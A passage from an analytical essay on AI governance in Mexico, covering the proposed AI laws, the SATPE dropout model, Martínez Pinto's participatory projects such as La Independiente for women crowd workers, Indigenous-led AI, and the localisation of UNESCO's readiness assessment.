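UNESCO thought Mexico was well placed on privacy and access to information. The country ranked second of 138 for its law on the right to information, although practice lagged behind. An autonomous institute, INAI, oversaw both that right and data protection, and UNESCO suggested that INAI and the telecommunications regulator could help govern AI. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished both bodies, and a government ministry took over INAI's main functions. Data protection law still applies to a system like SATPE, but a parent can no longer take a complaint to an autonomous national institute.

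Legislators have introduced several bills. In 2023 the deputy Ignacio Loyola proposed a law on the ethics of AI and robotics, with a national ethics council. Members of Morena, the governing party, followed with bills in April 2025 and February 2026. The second, by the senator Karina Ruiz, would create a national AI law. In *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Ruiz (2026) discusses the risk of bias in public administration and points to the expert committees on ethics that the OECD, the European Commission and Spain set up. A few months earlier, Bautista Villegas (2025) had proposed a general law on behalf of the Green Party in *Ley General para el Desarrollo Ético y Tecnológico de la Inteligencia Artificial*.

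In Mexico, a general law divides duties among the federation, the states and the municipalities, while a federal law covers matters that belong to the federation. SATPE belongs to a state ministry, so a federal law might not cover it. Congress usually needs explicit authority in the constitution to pass a general law, and article 73 lists its powers. This is probably why the Cámara de Diputados (2026), the lower house, had a bill before it in March to amend that article on AI. Such an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both chambers and the approval of most state legislatures, so a general law would be slow to pass even with a supportive majority.

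El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial* describes one proposal for a National AI Authority that would issue certificates, impose sanctions and publish yearly reports on new risks. It would also protect "neurorights", meaning people's mental privacy and freedom of thought, when a technology might interfere with them. The attraction of such an authority is that it could enforce rules, for example by ordering Guanajuato to tell families about SATPE or fining a supplier that hid a model's errors. But it would need staff who understood schools, hospitals and factories, and a definition of AI broad enough to cover all three could burden a small firm using a chatbot.

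Sector rules avoid some of this. An education authority could require separate false-negative figures for girls and boys for every model that predicts dropout, and require schools to tell parents how they use the results. These rules can be exact because they don't also have to work for factory robots. But sector rules also leave gaps. Recruitment software may not clearly belong to either the labour ministry or the data protection authority, and a weak ministry will probably write weak rules.

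Voluntary principles are the quickest to adopt, and Mexico already has ten federal ones, the Chapultepec Principles of January 2026. One of them opposes automating decisions that can't be explained. It is unclear whether this covers SATPE, because the model's scores are hard to explain to a parent, but a head teacher decides what to do with the list. A ministry could argue that it has automated a warning and not a decision, and because the principles are voluntary, no regulator would have to rule on that argument.

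Mexico can combine these approaches. A short general law could require public notice, a register and a right to complain, and leave the tests for each kind of system to sector rules. Without waiting for Congress, a state could also require access for auditors in its own purchasing contracts. The USMCA's digital trade chapter restricts when governments can demand a foreign company's source code, but it does not cover government procurement.

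The federal AI measures known to be in place by December 2026 are the voluntary principles from January and the National AI Plan from September. It isn't clear whether any of the bills has become law. Older laws on personal data and discrimination also apply to AI, though they weren't written for predictive models.

No public statement by Martínez Pinto on these bills has come to light, and the three documents she signed or co-wrote contain no preference between a general AI law and the alternatives. Her preface to the roadmap supports governance that puts well-being and human rights first, which a statute or sector rules could do. The joint roadmap itself mentions laws, policies and standards together, and organisations are asked to act within their own powers. The 2026 trade paper puts more weight on predictable rules, because companies planning new factories need to know what to expect.

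## Who takes part in building and governing AI

Pupils and parents, whom a system like SATPE affects most, did not take part in the Guanajuato workshops. Elsewhere, Martínez Pinto has argued that the people AI affects, particularly in the Global South, should help build and govern it.

Martínez Pinto, in *Diversidad, equidad e inclusión en la práctica*, the Spanish version of her 2024 article, makes this case through examples and doesn't set it out in steps. Reconstructed from the article and from joint and institutional texts, the argument runs roughly like this:

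1. People in the region supply labour, data and cultural knowledge to AI.
2. Most of the design and rule-making happens elsewhere.
3. Outsiders tend to miss local needs.
4. The groups affected should therefore lead, and not only answer questions in a consultation.

The region supplies labour for AI through crowd workers, who do small paid online tasks such as transcribing audio, labelling images, moderating content and translating text. PIT Policy Lab's project brief *Incorporación de la perspectiva de género en el trabajo colectivo de IA* cites an estimate that Venezuelans made up 75% of the workforce on the main AI crowd work platforms after 2018. But working on a product doesn't usually bring a right to govern it. Someone who sews shirts for a foreign brand can demand fair pay and safe conditions, but few people would say they should also vote on next year's designs. The argument for a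 say in governance is stronger for people whom AI systems rate or sort, such as the pupils in SATPE, because they bear the errors whether or not they helped build the system.

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) reports that research and technical development take place mostly in the Global North, while the labelling usually goes to low-income countries. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, makes a similar complaint about labour policy, but its consultations covered Africa and Asia and so offer little evidence about Latin America. The region has also designed plenty of technology itself. *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* lists Chile's Cybersyn, a state computing project of the 1970s, along with free software movements in Brazil and feminist technology projects in Costa Rica. The claim that design happens mostly in the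 Global North fits large AI models and crowd work platforms better than it fits public systems, which a local ministry may commission.

SATPE also counts against the idea that outsiders miss local needs, because a consortium that included foreign organisations, rather than the state's own officials, raised the question of gender. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that people who don't live with a problem tend to overlook parts of it, whatever country they come from.

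One practical difficulty for the call for leadership is "participation-washing", which Gao and colleagues describe as involving people for show without sharing power. Their own project shows how an organiser might avoid it. In a series of workshops, journalists and activists labelled news reports about violence against women, discussed their interpretations, and considered whether AI should have any role in such reporting. This last discussion matters because participants have limited influence if they can't question the project itself. Workshops also take time away from paid work for people who earn by the task, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to compensate participants without making the relationship purely transactional.

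### La Independiente

PIT Policy Lab applied these ideas in La Independiente, a project on women who do crowd work in Latin America. It spent more than two years on the project with Puentech Lab and labs at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and Northeastern University in Boston. The partners surveyed workers on Toloka, a crowd work platform, and then designed software with crowd workers' help.

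Accounts of the sample differ. PIT Policy Lab's brief describes a survey of 60 women. An earlier academic paper, also called *La Independiente*, reports 55 women. A later paper with the same title, which Martínez Pinto co-wrote (De Los Santos, García and colleagues, 2023), reports 60 respondents from 12 countries, most of them women. Perhaps 55 of the 60 were women. In her article, Martínez Pinto mentions interviews with more than 60 women, which might include some who joined later stages.

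These small differences affect one of the project's claims. De Los Santos and colleagues conclude from the survey that most Latin American crowd workers are women, whereas the brief gives the share as one in five. If the team set out to survey women, the survey can't show what share of all crowd workers are women.

Of the women who answered the survey, 75% did crowd work in addition to caring for their families, according to Martínez Pinto, and more than half had to negotiate their family and care duties before they could do it. In a sample of 60, that would be 45 women and more than 30, respectively. Most wanted to learn from experienced workers how to handle tasks, build skills and manage their money. De Los Santos and colleagues add that 63% of respondents relied on translation apps. Workers in the study said they spent a lot of time translating instructions, which a platform that pays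 by the task presumably doesn't pay for.

The team used these findings, and ideas from design sessions with crowd workers, to make three tools. One is a web plug-in that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a work biography from a form about the worker's strengths and experience. Another plug-in provides a virtual coach for interviews with clients. The third is the La Independiente platform, where workers describe their skills, comment on tasks they have done and get advice from a conversational assistant.

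The assistant first sorts each question by whether it is about other workers, crowd work platforms or something else. If a worker wants to find someone who knows translation, the assistant converts her question and the stored profiles into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are and returns the three closest profiles. For a question about a task, it searches workers' comments instead. ChatGPT answers the remaining questions. To train the sorting step, the team collected about 2,000 sample questions through a task on Toloka, itself a crowd work platform.

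The tools may not suit the women in the original survey. The team recruited people for the design sessions on Upwork, a site for freelancers, and looked for those whose work generative AI might replace, such as writers and translators. This could explain why two of the three tools help workers present themselves to clients. A woman who labels images on Toloka probably never interviews with clients, and a better biography won't get her more work.

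Even freelancers may face a problem that a better biography can't fix. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the site Freelancer in which Latin American workers were 42% less likely to win jobs from employers in Spain. The plug-in is meant to bring out a worker's cultural identity, which might put some of those employers off. The paper also cites a three-year randomised trial in Nairobi, in which workers who received training and a place in a platform's hiring pool earned more, on average, than those who received only training. Access to jobs seems to have helped them more than further training would have.

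No figures have been found on how many women used La Independiente or whether it changed their pay or working conditions. De Los Santos and colleagues describe a prototype and a planned pilot, with UNAM and Northeastern in charge. The prototype did not verify users' information or review their posts, which is a serious gap in an online community for women, especially since the project had identified harassment as a problem on crowd work platforms.

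### Demands on the platforms

In July 2023 the project held a two-day online forum on platform policy, with 40 people on the first day and 26 on the second. The A+ Alliance, the network that supported the project, had announced it on its page *Prototype* as a meeting of crowd workers, platforms and experts. Martínez Pinto reports that the forum led to recommendations that platforms audit pay, explain how they calculate it and set up complaint channels that work. The recommendations also included training clients to treat workers fairly, connecting women with mentors and rewarding employers who hire and promote equitably. De Los Santos and colleagues suggest lower fees or a badge as the reward.

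A pay audit could be the most useful of these measures, but it would have to cover more than prices. If a platform pays everyone five cents an image, comparing prices will show no gap between women and men. Women could still earn less because the platform offers them fewer well-paid tasks, or because a good task disappears while they are feeding a child. An auditor would need each worker's hourly earnings and a record of the tasks the platform offered them. Much of that data belongs to the platform, so an outsider could hardly do the audit without its cooperation.

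The project's evidence of unequal pay comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American platform. The gap on Toloka could be larger or smaller, which is a good reason to audit that platform. But the recommendations leave the decision to the platforms, and De Los Santos and colleagues do not report that any platform agreed. A client who harasses workers may also pay well, so a complaint channel needs someone with the power to remove that client.

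### Whether women want a tool for women

The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues complicates the idea of a platform made for women. It covered 100 Toloka workers in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Half were women, 36% were from Venezuela and 24% were from Brazil. The survey is not independent of La Independiente, because Maya De Los Santos and Saiph Savage worked on both, and the 2023 paper thanks Gianna Williams, the survey's lead author. This overlap probably makes the awkward findings more believable, since De Los Santos and Savage had already helped to build a tool for women.

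Respondents wanted more contact with other workers (an average score of 3.58 out of 5) but did not feel close to them. Only 22% had used technology to connect. Some thought their peers cared only about quick money, and one described Facebook groups where people mostly boasted about their earnings. Williams and colleagues blame Toloka for rewarding efficiency over contact between workers. They may be right, but some people probably choose crowd work because they like working alone, and the two explanations can't be separated using the survey.

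Williams and colleagues report that 66% of women, 50% of men and 64% of workers overall wanted contact, but with equal numbers of women and men, the overall figure should be 58%. Women reported trying a wider range of tools to find other workers, while men mostly used WhatsApp.

Respondents also disagreed that gender affects how people do on the platform, rating the statement 2.10 out of 5. The researchers had expected women to report more difficulties. They conclude that workers resisted gender-based tools and preferred neutral ones. This goes further than the answers they present, which are about how the platform treats men and women. A woman could think Toloka treats everyone alike and still enjoy a forum for women.

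The answers also don't show that Toloka is neutral. A worker sees only her own tasks and pay, and Williams and colleagues doubt that Toloka's algorithm treats women and men equally. *Hidden inequalities*, a peer-reviewed study of online micro-tasks, finds that this work becomes a "third shift" for women who already have heavy schedules. That fits La Independiente's findings on family care. A platform could apply the same rules to everyone and still favour people who can work at a computer without interruption.

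La Independiente risks attracting too few women. Its assistant relies on users' profiles and comments, so it can offer little advice if few people join. The team could open the platform to all workers and add a private space for women who want one. It could also randomly send women one of two invitations to the same platform, one describing it as for women and the other as for everybody, and compare how many join and stay. Williams and colleagues call for research on whether community tools for one gender are justified. They also acknowledge that their 100 respondents are not a representative sample. All of them had their own computers and knew English, so the survey probably missed poorer workers.

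The case for pay audits survives all this. An auditor can look for a gap whether or not the workers believe there is one.

### Indigenous peoples and AI

The strongest call for an affected group to lead comes from PIT Policy Lab's 2021–2023 work with UNESCO on AI and Indigenous peoples. Martínez Pinto describes the resulting report, *Inteligencia Artificial y Pueblos Indígenas*, as the first Spanish-language document on the subject to focus on Latin America and the Caribbean.

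By her account, the report describes AI as a possible way to preserve Indigenous identities and heritage and to revive languages. But outside developers drive most of the projects, know too little about communities' priorities and usually exclude their leaders. The report therefore recommends that Indigenous communities help write ethical rules for AI and lead its development. It also recommends better access to technology and digital literacy, without which communities may struggle to lead.

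A project led by a community could be quite different from one where the community is only consulted. Suppose a university wants to build speech recognition for an Indigenous language. In a consultation, researchers might ask elders for their views and then decide which recordings to use. If the community led, it would decide whether to build the system, who could use the recordings and whether a company could sell the result. It could do this with few programmers of its own, as long as it controlled the money or the recordings.

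Members of a community may also disagree with each other. Elders might want to restrict sacred stories while younger speakers want an app that includes them. Asking for "Indigenous leadership" doesn't settle who should decide, and a developer could pick the leader most likely to agree. The report would need to address this for its main recommendation to work.

Martínez Pinto says the report uses examples from Latin America, but her summary names none. The best evidence for her argument would be an Indigenous-led project that succeeded where an outside one failed. Without such an example, the summary makes a good case that communities have a right to lead, but a weaker case that their leadership produces better technology.

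The report relies on an extensive literature review, which is a reasonable way to find out who ran the published projects and whether Indigenous leaders had a role. But it is a poor way to learn what communities want now, because a community that turned a project down may not have published anything about it. Martínez Pinto's summary doesn't mention interviews or Indigenous co-authors. If Indigenous organisations did help write or review the report, that would make its call for leadership more convincing.

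### "Context Matters" and UNESCO's assessment

Martínez Pinto has since worked on participation by governments as well as communities. In February 2026 UNESCO published *Context Matters: Localising UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology*, which she wrote with Adya Danaditya, Shazade Jameson and a fourth co-author. As its title indicates, the report aims to adapt the readiness assessment to local conditions. The entry for the report on the fourth co-author's *News & Updates* page does not describe the proposed changes or who wrote which part.

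The method already allows some adaptation. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* breaks each of the assessment's five subject areas into indicators that use both numbers and descriptions. National experts carry out the assessment, and ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* quotes the principle that there is "no one size fits all" approach. But a question that doesn't fit the country still limits what a local expert can do.

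Localising the assessment could mean changing who answers its questions. According to the co-author's page, four consultations in Panama in March 2026, held in Panama City, Chitré and Chiriquí, drew more than 100 participants. Honduras held sessions in Tegucigalpa and San Pedro Sula. In Índice Latam, a consultant named Guridi, who is probably the same co-author, praises Chile's assessment for including public views on AI. Meetings outside the capital should help, though they would repeat a familiar problem if most participants were officials and academics.

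It could also mean changing the questions. Mexico's national assessment, for example, might cover whether state ministries use AI to rate pupils or patients, and whether they tell the families. This would matter less in a country where one national ministry runs all the schools. But countries are harder to compare when each answers different questions. UNESCO could keep a common core of questions and let each country add its own, which seems a better compromise than making a single questionnaire longer.

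Martínez Pinto is a member of two UNESCO networks, AI Ethics Experts without Borders and Women4Ethical AI, according to the Baker Institute. The first helps countries develop policies after an assessment. The second brings together female experts to promote gender equality in AI, according to GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*.

No statement by Martínez Pinto on risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it, has come to light.
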